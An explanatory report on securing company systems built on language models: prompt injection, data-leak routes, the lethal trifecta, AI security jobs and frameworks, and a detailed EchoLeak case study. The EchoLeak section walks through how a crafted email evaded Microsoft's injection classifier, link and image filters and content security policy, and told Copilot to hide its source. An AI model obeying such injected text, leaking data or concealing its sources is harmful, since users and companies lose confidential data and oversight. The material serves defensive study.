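# Security of company systems built on large language models: prompt security engineering and risk assessment

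## How companies connect language models to their data, and how attacks and leaks arise

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, and can request actions, in response to the text it receives. On its own, it has no information about a particular company's customers or contracts. Companies therefore build integrations, which let an LLM read their data or act in their systems, for instance to search staff email or look up a customer's order and refund it. Each integration also creates new ways for attacks and leaks to happen. A stranger can email the company text that the model will read, and data from a spreadsheet that nobody has opened for years can appear in an answer.

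The specialists who assess such paths are usually called AI security engineers, or sometimes prompt security engineers. Much of their work is ordinary computer security, such as checking access permissions, logging and supplier contracts. But one problem, prompt injection, is specific to LLMs. It occurs when the model treats text as an instruction instead of as data to process.

### One request, from question to log

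Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant sold with Word, Outlook and Teams, is a convenient example because Microsoft has published most of the path a request takes. An employee in purchasing might ask Copilot what the packaging supplier has written about a late delivery, and ask it to draft a reply.

An employee writes the question but may not have written everything sent with it. Microsoft lets users attach files, images, links and text, so an employee can send a question with a PDF that a supplier wrote.

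Before the question reaches the model, the software adds further instructions, and Microsoft calls the result an enriched prompt. The fixed part of those instructions is the system prompt, which the assistant's operator writes in advance. Microsoft writes it for Copilot, while a company that builds its own assistant has its own developers write it. Outsiders cannot normally change a system prompt, but users sometimes get a model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore advise designers to assume that others may recover it and to keep secrets such as passwords out of it.

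Copilot then searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material and adds what it finds. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The context is everything the model reads before it answers: the system prompt, the question, the retrieved documents, and later the results of any tools. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, the search runs with the employee's own permissions, so Copilot cannot reach a file that the employee could not open. These permissions control who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Copilot may read the supplier's email because it is in the employee's mailbox, and anyone who knows the address could have sent a similar one.

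Data may also leave Microsoft 365 at this point. If web search is on, Copilot composes a query and sends it to Bing, which Microsoft notes operates separately from Microsoft 365 and handles data under different terms. In a 2024 example from Microsoft, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company named Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. Copilot sends only two short queries, on Fabrikam's strategy and its financials. They omit the word "acquisition" and the identities of the user and the employer, but they include Fabrikam's name.

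A model can do more than answer questions by calling tools, which are functions that the software makes available to it, such as searching a mailbox or issuing a refund. An LLM that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools is an agent. Whatever a tool returns is added to the context, so the tool's provider can insert text that the model will read, and so can anyone who writes the records that the tool fetches. The provider also reads the request that the model sends. For Copilot's add-on tools, according to the same 2024 documentation, that request can draw on the question, earlier conversations and any data the employee has access to. Microsoft requires a person to start or approve actions that change or send content, such as emailing the draft to the supplier. An integration has excessive agency if it skips this step where it matters, or gives the model more functions or permissions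 than its task needs.

Microsoft describes a post-processing stage between the model's output and the answer on the screen, with further retrieval, security and privacy checks, and the generation of commands for the application. The employee then reads the answer, and under some conditions someone else does too. If the application displays images from the web, the browser requests each one, without a click from the user, from the server named in the output, and the requested address can carry data to that server. Microsoft (2025) lists this among the known ways of stealing data through an assistant.

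Copilot keeps the question and the answer in the employee's chat history and, for compliance purposes, in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, which compliance administrators can search. Microsoft also lets members of one designated role group view the text of prompts and answers in Purview, its data-governance product. A separate audit log records the user, the time, the files that Copilot opened and, according to Microsoft's documentation, flags for detected injection and jailbreak attempts, but it identifies messages by number. TechInformed quotes Microsoft's playbook for investigators: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." An investigator therefore needs the audit log to see which files Copilot opened and the stored conversations to read what was written. The stored conversations are also a second copy of any confidential material in the answers, with a different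 set of readers from the original files.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the research on these attacks, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message, and d all the retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as data. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who writes a message u that makes the model depart from its operator's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and instead hides instructions in an email, document, web page or record that enters the context as part of d. The instructions take effect when the model reads that text for a user, who is the victim and may have typed something innocent.

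Vendors rank these channels by authority. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the developer's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and tool results have none. Text that a user quotes in a message also has none, even though it arrives with the user's own words. An injection succeeds when text with less authority overrides an instruction with more.

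Jailbreaking instead targets the model's safety training, to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse. It need not involve company data or an operator's instructions, and Damianakis and Psounis do not count an attack as an injection, however it is phrased, if there is no instruction to override. Someone who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, but has broken the shop's rules rather than the model maker's safety rules. The two kinds of attack can overlap, and usage varies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak may be a kind of prompt injection, or the goal of one. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it only for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for directly tricking a model.

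Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore injection, because they think a model that recites a dangerous recipe embarrasses only its vendor. But when injection makes a company's assistant forward a customer file, the company has to deal with the leak.

Not every injection does harm. Systems include outside text in the context so that it can influence the answer, and Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact on the user, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

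### Why the flaw persists

The model receives its context as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software inserts labels between the parts to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, but these labels have little effect on how the model processes the text.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how labels and writing style affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight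 model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of a model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. Style outweighed the label when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, with those passages still scoring 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Ye and colleagues found results similar to those from the gardening conversation in other models, and their measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, they compared the classifier's readings with the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate rose from 2% where the model confused the source of the text least to 70% where it did so most. On this account, a model follows a command in a web page because the command sounds like something a user would write.

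There is also a formal argument that training alone cannot close the gap. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "should" becomes the same list whether it comes from the system prompt or from a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anything could recover the source of a text from such internal representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

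P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted text differ from those of untrusted text. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide, which makes the best guess a coin toss, and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible detector would still be wrong about one item in twenty. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can encode the same content in unlimited ways, while training covers only finitely many, and conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

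The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the richer representations that a model builds from whole passages. The theorem is only as strong as that assumption, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make it plausible. The result also concerns guarantees and does not show how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model.

Some designs fall outside the proof. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or its architecture could prevent one from influencing certain computations on the other. Ordinary software that the model does not control could also decide whether a tool call goes ahead. This last design is the only one a company can use without building its own model.

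### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Security staff know this flaw well and how to fix it, which is why the resemblance worries the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against relying on the comparison.

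The comparison with the web form accurately describes what goes wrong. David C describes a recruitment system in which an LLM scores each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and text that should have been data works as an instruction, as it did in the web form.

The comparison with SQL injection fails on prevention. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and developers can enforce the difference with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the engine strictly as a value, so the engine never runs it. An LLM has no such built-in distinction, because it predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions to data, or mark the data for it, but neither method gives the underlying technology a way to separate the two. David C concludes that prompt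 injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. OpenAI took a similar view about its Atlas browser in the same month, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

David C prefers to compare an LLM instead to a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers should assume that an attacker who gets text into the context can use every tool the model has. David C takes a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant that reads emails from strangers would have no privileged tools.

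Pant and colleagues use a different precedent, the buffer overflow, in which data that an attacker writes into a computer's memory runs as code. Engineers needed roughly three decades of changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages to contain it. David C, however, counts buffer overflows, like SQL injection, among the flaws that have a proper remedy. They agree, though, that something must enforce the separation, and that nothing in today's LLMs does. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, after a great many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears that companies are now repeating this with LLMs.

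### Four routes by which data leaks

Data leakage means that confidential data reaches a person or system not entitled to it. It can happen even without an attacker, and prompt injection causes only some leaks.

Exfiltration is a leak that an attacker causes deliberately. Microsoft describes two stages, in which the injected instructions first make the model find or summarise something valuable and then make it send the result out. The data can leave through the image request described above, a link that the user clicks, or a tool that writes to a public place. Even a tool that sends no text can leak a little information if the attacker can observe whether the model called it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed exfiltration without any click. Microsoft notes that such an attacker can reach only what the deceived user can reach. The possible damage therefore depends on the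 user's access, which is extensive for a finance director, for example.

Permissions that are too broad leak data even without an attacker. Suppose a salary file was once shared with the whole company, but nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches everything an employee is allowed to open will find the file without breaking any permission rule. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent this kind of leak, because it involves no injection. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to identify overshared sites and control access to them when preparing for Copilot.

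Staff also send data out themselves by pasting it into outside chatbots, usually to get a job done. The usual control is data loss prevention (DLP), which uses rules and software to stop people or programs from processing or sending data that is marked or recognised as sensitive. Microsoft's version can block an employee from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override. It does this on Windows computers that the company has enrolled, so it doesn't cover an employee's own laptop.

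Finally, data can leak from a supplier. If an outside service stores prompts and answers, a break-in there or a dishonest operator with access to the logs can expose them without anyone touching the company's own systems. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs, but such promises cover only particular services. Microsoft told customers in 2024 that the service running Copilot's model did not store their data, but for add-on tools it referred them to each tool's own privacy statement and terms.

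Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a control for one location does little to protect another. For example, strict permissions on retrieval do not protect a password that a developer has put in the system prompt.

### The lethal trifecta as a test

In June 2025, Willison published a quick test for exfiltration risk called the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

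An email assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages meets all three conditions, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and outgoing mail can carry data out. A stranger's email could direct the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Requiring the owner to approve each outgoing message reduces this risk, but Willison also counts loaded images and clickable links as ways for data to leave, so the test also applies to what the assistant displays.

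The NCSC's recruitment system would meet only two of the trifecta's three conditions if it held other applicants' details and read CVs from strangers but could do nothing except show the recruiter a score. A hidden line in a CV could not then make the system send those details to the candidate who wrote it, though it might still get that candidate an interview. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so a system that passes can still make corrupted decisions. If a developer later added a tool for emailing applicants, the system would meet the third condition and no longer pass.

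The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Willison worries that tools that are harmless individually may together complete the trifecta. A single connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store code, completed it alone because it could read public comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes. Willison also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route through which data could leave, but the models still followed instructions in the content they read.

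### From a flaw to a risk

Risk combines likelihood, how probable a harmful event is, with impact, how much damage it would do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add exposure, the extent to which attackers can reach the system, though many assessors count this as part of likelihood.

A test result gives only part of the likelihood of an incident. OpenAI describes an email injection, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. That high success rate applies only once the hostile email has arrived and the user has made a request of that kind, so the likelihood of an incident also depends on how likely those two events are. It depends on the attacker's persistence too, because an attacker can send the email to a thousand people.

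Impact depends on what the model can reach and do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a hostile sentence that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Impact is the part of the risk that a company controls most directly, since it chooses the model's permissions and tools. The risk that remains after controls are in place is the residual risk, and someone has to accept it. David C expects the residual risk of prompt injection never to reach zero, and advises that an LLM may be the wrong technology for a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk.

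## How employers and standards bodies define the job

Someone has to estimate these risks for a company and propose limits on what the model may do. A later section works through the steps for a fictional insurer. Almost no employer calls this person a prompt security engineer. The closest match is a 2025 advertisement from Vulcan for a "Prompt and AI Security Engineer", which the heading shortens to "AI Security Engineer".

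### Titles in use

AIFT makes Vulcan, a product that tests generative AI systems for weaknesses and monitors them in use, according to another of the company's advertisements, *GenAI Security Researcher (Open Ranks), Vulcan*. The engineer would work with Vulcan's customers to fit security software to their applications and models and to refine prompts.

Job boards show the same pattern. ZipRecruiter's *Prompt Engineering Security Jobs (NOW HIRING)* (2026) mostly lists posts under other titles, such as Staff AI Security Engineer and Senior AI Engineer. ZipRecruiter puts average US pay for "prompt engineering security" at $152,773 a year, but it reports that exactly half the openings are full-time and exactly half are remote, which suggests there are very few. JobsGlitch's *Prompt Engineering For Security Jobs* listed none. Rise's *Prompt Injection Jobs* listed eight, including an AI Security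 Engineer at True Zero Technologies and a Senior Security Engineer at Decagon. Each board applies its own tags, so these counts are rough.

"Prompt engineer" is a rare job title, even without the word "security". In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) searched LinkedIn postings from 60 countries on one day in April 2025 for the exact titles of prompt engineer and four established data and AI jobs. Of the 20,662 postings they collected, 72 (about 0.35%) were for prompt engineers. They argue that this was probably near the peak, because people still wrote most prompts by hand and agents have since taken over some of that work.

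People with ordinary security titles probably do most of the work. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) presents the AI Workforce Consortium's analysis of job postings in the G7 countries. The consortium includes Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Security Engineer was the most common title, with 18% of cybersecurity postings, followed by Cybersecurity Engineer or Analyst with 16%. None of the eight titles in the ranking mentions AI, and the lowest-ranked had 5% of postings. Yet 28.5% of postings between October 2025 and March 2026 required AI skills, twice the share a year earlier. That figure overstates the demand for AI security because it includes jobs that only involve using AI.

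### What the advertisements ask for

Five advertisements give enough detail to compare. The bank Citi's *Artificial Intelligence Security Specialist EMEA* (2026) covers posts in four teams. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, advertised for a Staff AI Security Engineer on ZipRecruiter. Two unnamed employers each advertised for an *AI Security Engineer* on the job board isecjobs, one in May 2026 and the other in June. The fifth advertisement, on Jobverse, adds AI duties to the job of an application security specialist, who finds and fixes flaws in a company's software.

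In the table, threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Guardrails are rules or filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. A dash means nothing was stated.

| | Citi | CoreWeave, on ZipRecruiter | *AI Security Engineer*, June | *AI Security Engineer*, May | Jobverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
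| Threat modelling | Listed as a skill | Models, training data and agents | LLM risks | AI systems, with risk assessments | Agents, RAG and AI features |
| Adversarial testing | Tests new models | Injection, poisoned data, model theft | Leads red team exercises | Supports testing of AI uses | Agents and RAG |
| Supplier review | – | AI vendors, copilots and integrations | Outside AI services and open-source parts | Vendors and tools | Origin of models |
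| Design of controls | Containment and runtime controls for agents | Tool permissions, sandboxing, input and output checks | Guardrails, access rules, separation of customers | Guardrails and secure designs | Login, permissions and audit for agent connections |
| Monitoring | Agents in production | Audit trail of agents' actions | Logging and detection | – | Anomaly detection |
| Incident response | Response playbooks | – | Leads it | – | Supports the response team |
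| Main skills | Depth in AI, security or software engineering | Go, Python or similar; cloud; distributed systems | Python, access management, adversarial machine learning | LLM interfaces, cloud, code review | Application security, build pipelines, cloud |
| Experience | 5 to 10 or more years, by grade | 10 or more years | – | – | 10 to 15 or more years |
| Reporting line | Chief Information Security Office | – | – | – | – |
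| Pay | No figure | $188,000–275,000 base | – | – | – |

The five advertisements describe widely different jobs, but are too few to show how often employers ask for each part of the work. In the June post, one person is responsible for attacking the systems, repairing them and leading the response to incidents. The job in the May post involves more review of what other teams want to buy or build, and includes building AI integrations as well as securing them.

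Employers place great weight on ordinary security experience. CoreWeave wants ten years of security engineering but sets no minimum for AI experience. Virtual Vocations' listing for an *AI Security Engineer*, whose duties closely match those in the June post, calls for at least six years in security engineering, including significant work on AI or machine-learning systems.

Other pay figures are scarce. Another AI Security Engineer post on isecjobs offered $140,000–170,000. Across US cybersecurity postings, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that median advertised pay was 14.9% higher where the employer required AI skills. Employers tend to want these skills in senior posts, so seniority may explain part of the difference.

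### Prompt engineers, AI-assisted analysts and red teamers

If a company runs an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and drafts replies, a prompt engineer would rewrite its instructions until the drafts were accurate and polite. An AI security engineer would ask what happens when a supplier's email is malicious, which mailboxes the assistant can search, and whether it can send anything without approval.

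Some prompt engineering jobs sound like security jobs because of the employer or department they are in. An *InfoSec Solutions Prompt Engineer* builds prompt libraries, improves the model's accuracy and checks its outputs. Cyble is a cybersecurity firm, but its *Prompt / AI Engineer* designs and optimises prompts and retrieval. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a British example from July 2024, when the AI Safety Institute advertised for a Senior Prompt Engineer at £65,000–135,000 to draw out what advanced models could do in evaluations. Other jobs are hybrids, such as Handshake's *AI Prompt Engineer with DevSecOps*, which combines prompt design with securing how developers build and release software.

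Analysts who use AI for security work are a larger group. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "security of AI" (protecting AI systems) from "security through AI" (using AI to do security work). An analyst who uses a model to sort security alerts is doing the second. That analyst may never assess the model's permissions, even though an attacker who can write text into the alerts could try to influence how the model sorts them.

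Employers do not always distinguish between securing AI systems and using AI for security work. One of Citi's four teams designs the security of the bank's AI deployments, while another uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software and get them repaired. Both hire under the title AI Security Specialist. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, treats prompt engineering for security mainly as helping analysts use AI. In *7. AI Prompt Engineer / Security Applications*, he describes someone who builds prompts for a security team's AI tools and teaches colleagues to use them, though the duties also include testing for adversarial prompts.

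Red teamers do the adversarial testing in the table as a full-time job. Lakera's *AI Security Engineer*, for example, leads security assessments of AI systems for business customers, and the post requires only one to three years' experience. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, offers $100,000–220,000 for someone to develop new injection techniques against agents and assess clients' systems. The boundary between roles is blurred here as well, since Trail of Bits also wants the engineer to devise mitigations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, but reports no consensus on its scope or on how to judge the results.

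After a red teamer reports a finding, the company has to decide how to respond. If a tester extracts a customer file through an email, for example, the company could remove the mailbox search, require approval for outgoing messages or accept the risk. The AI security engineer prepares that decision, and needs to understand the business well enough to explain the downsides of each option.

### AI security in the NICE Framework

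In the United States, NIST maintains the NICE (National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education) Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity to give employers and trainers a common language for describing cybersecurity work and the abilities it needs. In a survey by SANS and its certification arm GIAC, presented in NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow’s Workforce* (2026), 56% of organisations used workforce frameworks of this kind to write job requirements, up from 46% a year earlier.

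The framework describes jobs as work roles. A work role, such as Cybercrime Investigation, lists tasks and the knowledge and skills each requires, so an employer can easily turn it into a job description. AI security is instead a competency area, which NIST (2024) defines as a cluster of knowledge and skill statements in one domain, applicable across many work roles. A systems tester and a privacy officer might both need parts of it. Because a competency area contains no tasks, an employer who looks up AI security will learn what staff should know but will still have to decide who reviews suppliers or responds to incidents.

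NIST has redefined the area. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduces the description from version 2.0.0, which covers three abilities: securing AI against cyberattacks, making sure it is adequately contained where it is used, and reducing the threat from AI when it or its users have malicious intent. This is close to the job in the advertisements, where Citi wants people to design containment for agents and CoreWeave wants limits on what agents can execute.

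NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, released on 3 December 2025, instead describes the capability to understand AI systems and use them securely, to gain their benefits while limiting the risks. The description no longer includes attack and containment. An accountant who knows which files not to paste into a chatbot would meet part of the new description but hardly any of the old one.

The same release included the first published list of the area's contents, with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 31 new knowledge statements and seven new skill statements for the list. The other 52, more than half of the total, were already in the framework for other kinds of security work. This suggests that NIST sees AI security largely as an extension of existing expertise, though the count doesn't reflect how difficult each item is.

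NIST has not added an AI work role to its NICE Framework. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released on 28 April, added a work role for managing supply-chain risk and updated the competency areas for cryptography and secure software development. It was still the newest version in NIST's *Change Logs* when NIST updated that page on 21 May. NIST's *NICE Framework Public Comments* lists three work roles proposed over the preceding winter, on supply-chain risk, general risk management and running training programmes. NIST does plan to add AI-related tasks to existing work roles where they are relevant, and to new ones as it develops them.

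### What the security frameworks leave out

Unlike job frameworks, which describe people, security frameworks describe threats and controls, and AI security engineers use them to decide what to check. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include staff of Google, Cisco and Amazon, reviewed the main security frameworks from a defender's point of view in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). The paper found useful material in all of them, and a gap between the advice for boards and the advice for technicians.

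CoSAI judges that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify risks well but leaves them struggling to reduce them. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, documents attacks in detail but lacks matching countermeasures. CoSAI rates the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a software security organisation, as the most immediately practical on prompt injection and excessive agency, but found that it connects poorly with how large companies manage overall risk. CISA's "zero trust" model, which calls for checking every request instead of trusting anything inside the company network, explicitly leaves out recommendations on integrating AI.

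CoSAI traces these gaps to assumptions that come from ordinary software. Testers expect the same version of a program to behave the same way each time, but a model's output can change with its settings or the earlier conversation. Designers expect data and instructions to be kept separate, but an LLM does not separate them, as the previous section explained. CoSAI calls for better inventories of the AI a company runs, threat-modelling methods designed for AI, and incident procedures for when there is no infected computer to disconnect. It suggests that responders slow or cut off access to the affected model, filter its outputs for sensitive data, and preserve the prompts and answers as evidence. They must then work out which decisions the model influenced.

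Employers are hiring people to fill some of these gaps. CoreWeave wants its engineer to build the company's own classification of AI threats, and the employer on Jobverse wants a framework for assessing AI risk. Citi tells applicants: "The problems we're solving don't have playbooks yet." A year after CoSAI's review, Cisco argued instead that the standards exist but organisations lack the staff to apply them. The two positions are compatible, since a company without a specialist can make little use of a framework that needs one to translate it.

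Unlike the advertisements, CoSAI divides the work among five groups: leaders, engineers who build the controls, operations staff who monitor and respond, compliance staff, and red teams. The June post on isecjobs gives one engineer duties from at least three of these groups. A small company may have no alternative, but the same person then designs a control and judges whether it works.

### Certifications

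Certifications give employers some evidence of ability when job titles are this loosely defined. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 64% of organisations used them to validate security skills in general. AI certifications test different things.

CompTIA's *Closing the AI Security Skills Gap in Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SecAI+, a vendor-neutral certification. CompTIA, which sells IT certifications, says the skills gap covers both securing AI systems and using AI in defence, so the certificate is relevant to analysts as well as to people who assess integrations. Elsewhere, CompTIA argues that certification can give analysts, architects and IT managers a common baseline of AI risk literacy, aligned with the NICE Framework. That baseline is closer to a NICE competency area than to the advertised job.

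SANS's *SEC536* course teaches penetration testing of AI systems, the attacking side of the work. The security company Snyk runs a certification programme named after the job. Snyk's *The Rise of the AI Security Engineer* (2026) describes hands-on training in securing AI-written code, adversarial testing, the Model Context Protocol and OWASP's list for generative AI. At a conference in March 2026, Snyk also offered a certificate of completion for separate modules, which is weaker evidence of skill than passing an examination.

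Neither Citi nor CoreWeave lists a certification among its requirements. Both ask for experience building and securing large systems, and CoreWeave also asks for a record of influencing technical decisions across teams. Certificates may matter more to applicants who are changing fields and lack this experience.

### A lasting profession or a skill

Snyk makes the most direct case for a new profession. It argues that agents are unpredictable and may take a series of actions that nobody programmed. Application security teams learn to find mistakes in code, but prompt injection exploits the model's normal operation and may work even when the code has no mistakes. An agent with long-term memory can also pick up hostile instructions gradually, through exchanges that each look harmless. Snyk concludes that companies need specialists whose main job is securing these systems. In October 2025, it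 predicted that every Fortune 500 company would employ AI security engineers within three years.

Snyk sells a platform and training for these engineers, so it would benefit if the prediction came true. The prediction has little independent support. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 32% of organisations said that AI was creating AI security engineer roles, but SANS also sells training. In a job advertisement for this work, carried by The Rundown AI, Lakera says that AI security "is still being defined".

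The opposing view is that existing jobs will absorb the work. Vu and Oppenlaender consider prompt engineering in general a distinct skill useful in many professions, not a profession of its own. Lee expects better AI to reduce the need for specialised prompt engineers in security teams, and calls the job an entry-level step towards others. The post on Jobverse already combines AI work with an existing job. Five of its twenty duties concern AI directly, and most of the rest are routine application security, such as reviewing code and fixing misconfigured build systems.

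Privacy work is a parallel case. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of US job postings, found that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs, but also advertise dedicated AI governance jobs.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of work. The evidence on prompt engineers concerns people who write prompts, and little of it applies to people who decide what an agent may do with a payment system. Specialisms can also survive as separate jobs. Cloud security engineers account for 9% of the cybersecurity postings in Cisco's ranking, and application security engineers for 7%. Snyk itself expects AI security engineers to become as common as these, while every security team acquires some of their expertise.

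Whether prompt security becomes a separate profession depends largely on whether prompt injection gets a routine fix, as SQL injection did. Companies would not need specialists to apply a rule that any developer could follow. Until there is such a rule, someone has to judge what the model reads and what it can do in each integration. A bank that runs hundreds of agents will probably want specialists for this, while a firm that buys one packaged assistant is more likely to give the task to its existing security engineer.

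## Microsoft 365 Copilot: instructions hidden in an email, and confidentiality labels ignored

A firm that buys a packaged assistant does not write the filters and usually cannot inspect them. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot rely on Microsoft to stop a stranger's email from steering the assistant, and on Microsoft's settings to keep it away from their most sensitive messages. Both protections have failed at times. Since January 2025, security researchers have repeatedly found ways for an outsider to get company data out of Copilot. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot was summarising emails they had told it not to process. The cause was a fault in Microsoft's code.

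### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia (2025) gives Aim Labs' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the attack worked without the employee opening the email or following a link, although the employee had to ask Copilot something afterwards and Copilot's search had to select the attacker's email as relevant. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, assume only that the victim sometimes uses Copilot for ordinary work, such as summarising recent emails.

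Aim's researchers made Copilot's search more likely to pick the email by covering many common office subjects in it, such as leave and staff induction. They did not know how the retrieval worked internally, but this was enough in their tests. Nothing at this stage separated an outsider's email from the company's own documents. Once both were in the context, Microsoft relied on a series of filters.

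The first defence was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached the model. Aim's email got past the classifier because it read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that developers have few good collections of real injections to train such a classifier on, while an attacker can choose any subject, tone or language. More examples would not fully solve the problem, because much legitimate office email also consists of instructions to the recipient. A classifier strict enough to block all such email would make the assistant useless for email.

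The next control removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before displaying them. Such links can leak data included in the web address, because the server at that address records what visitors request. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that offers more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter caught the usual form but missed some others. That gap alone let an attacker show the employee a working link, but the employee still had to click it.

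The browser requests images automatically, so the user didn't have to click anything. Microsoft also filtered images from outside sites, but that filter had the same gap as the link filter.

The remaining obstacle was Copilot's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. It had several dozen entries, mostly Microsoft's own services, so the browser blocked images from the researchers' server. The researchers then searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and sites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A function in Teams worked without any action by the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's server, sending the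 data there in the process.

The browser enforced the content security policy correctly. Such a policy limits which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. Microsoft had treated its own domains as safe, although at least two of them would forward a request to an address the sender chose.

Copilot normally also lists the emails and files it used for an answer, which might have alerted an employee to an unfamiliar message. The injected text included an instruction to leave the email off that list. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would at most have seen what looked like a broken image.

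An attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context this way, including earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched for the question. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company causes the model to use internal data that the sender has no right to. It is a case of the confused deputy described earlier. Ravia argues that defenders should look for untrusted text causing the model to use private data, because the wording of the text may look innocent. Aim was developing a product based on that idea, so the argument also promotes its product, but the point about wording follows from how the email passed the classifier.

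### The repair, and the statement that no customer was affected

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made initial repairs in April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the day of Aim's public disclosure. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything.

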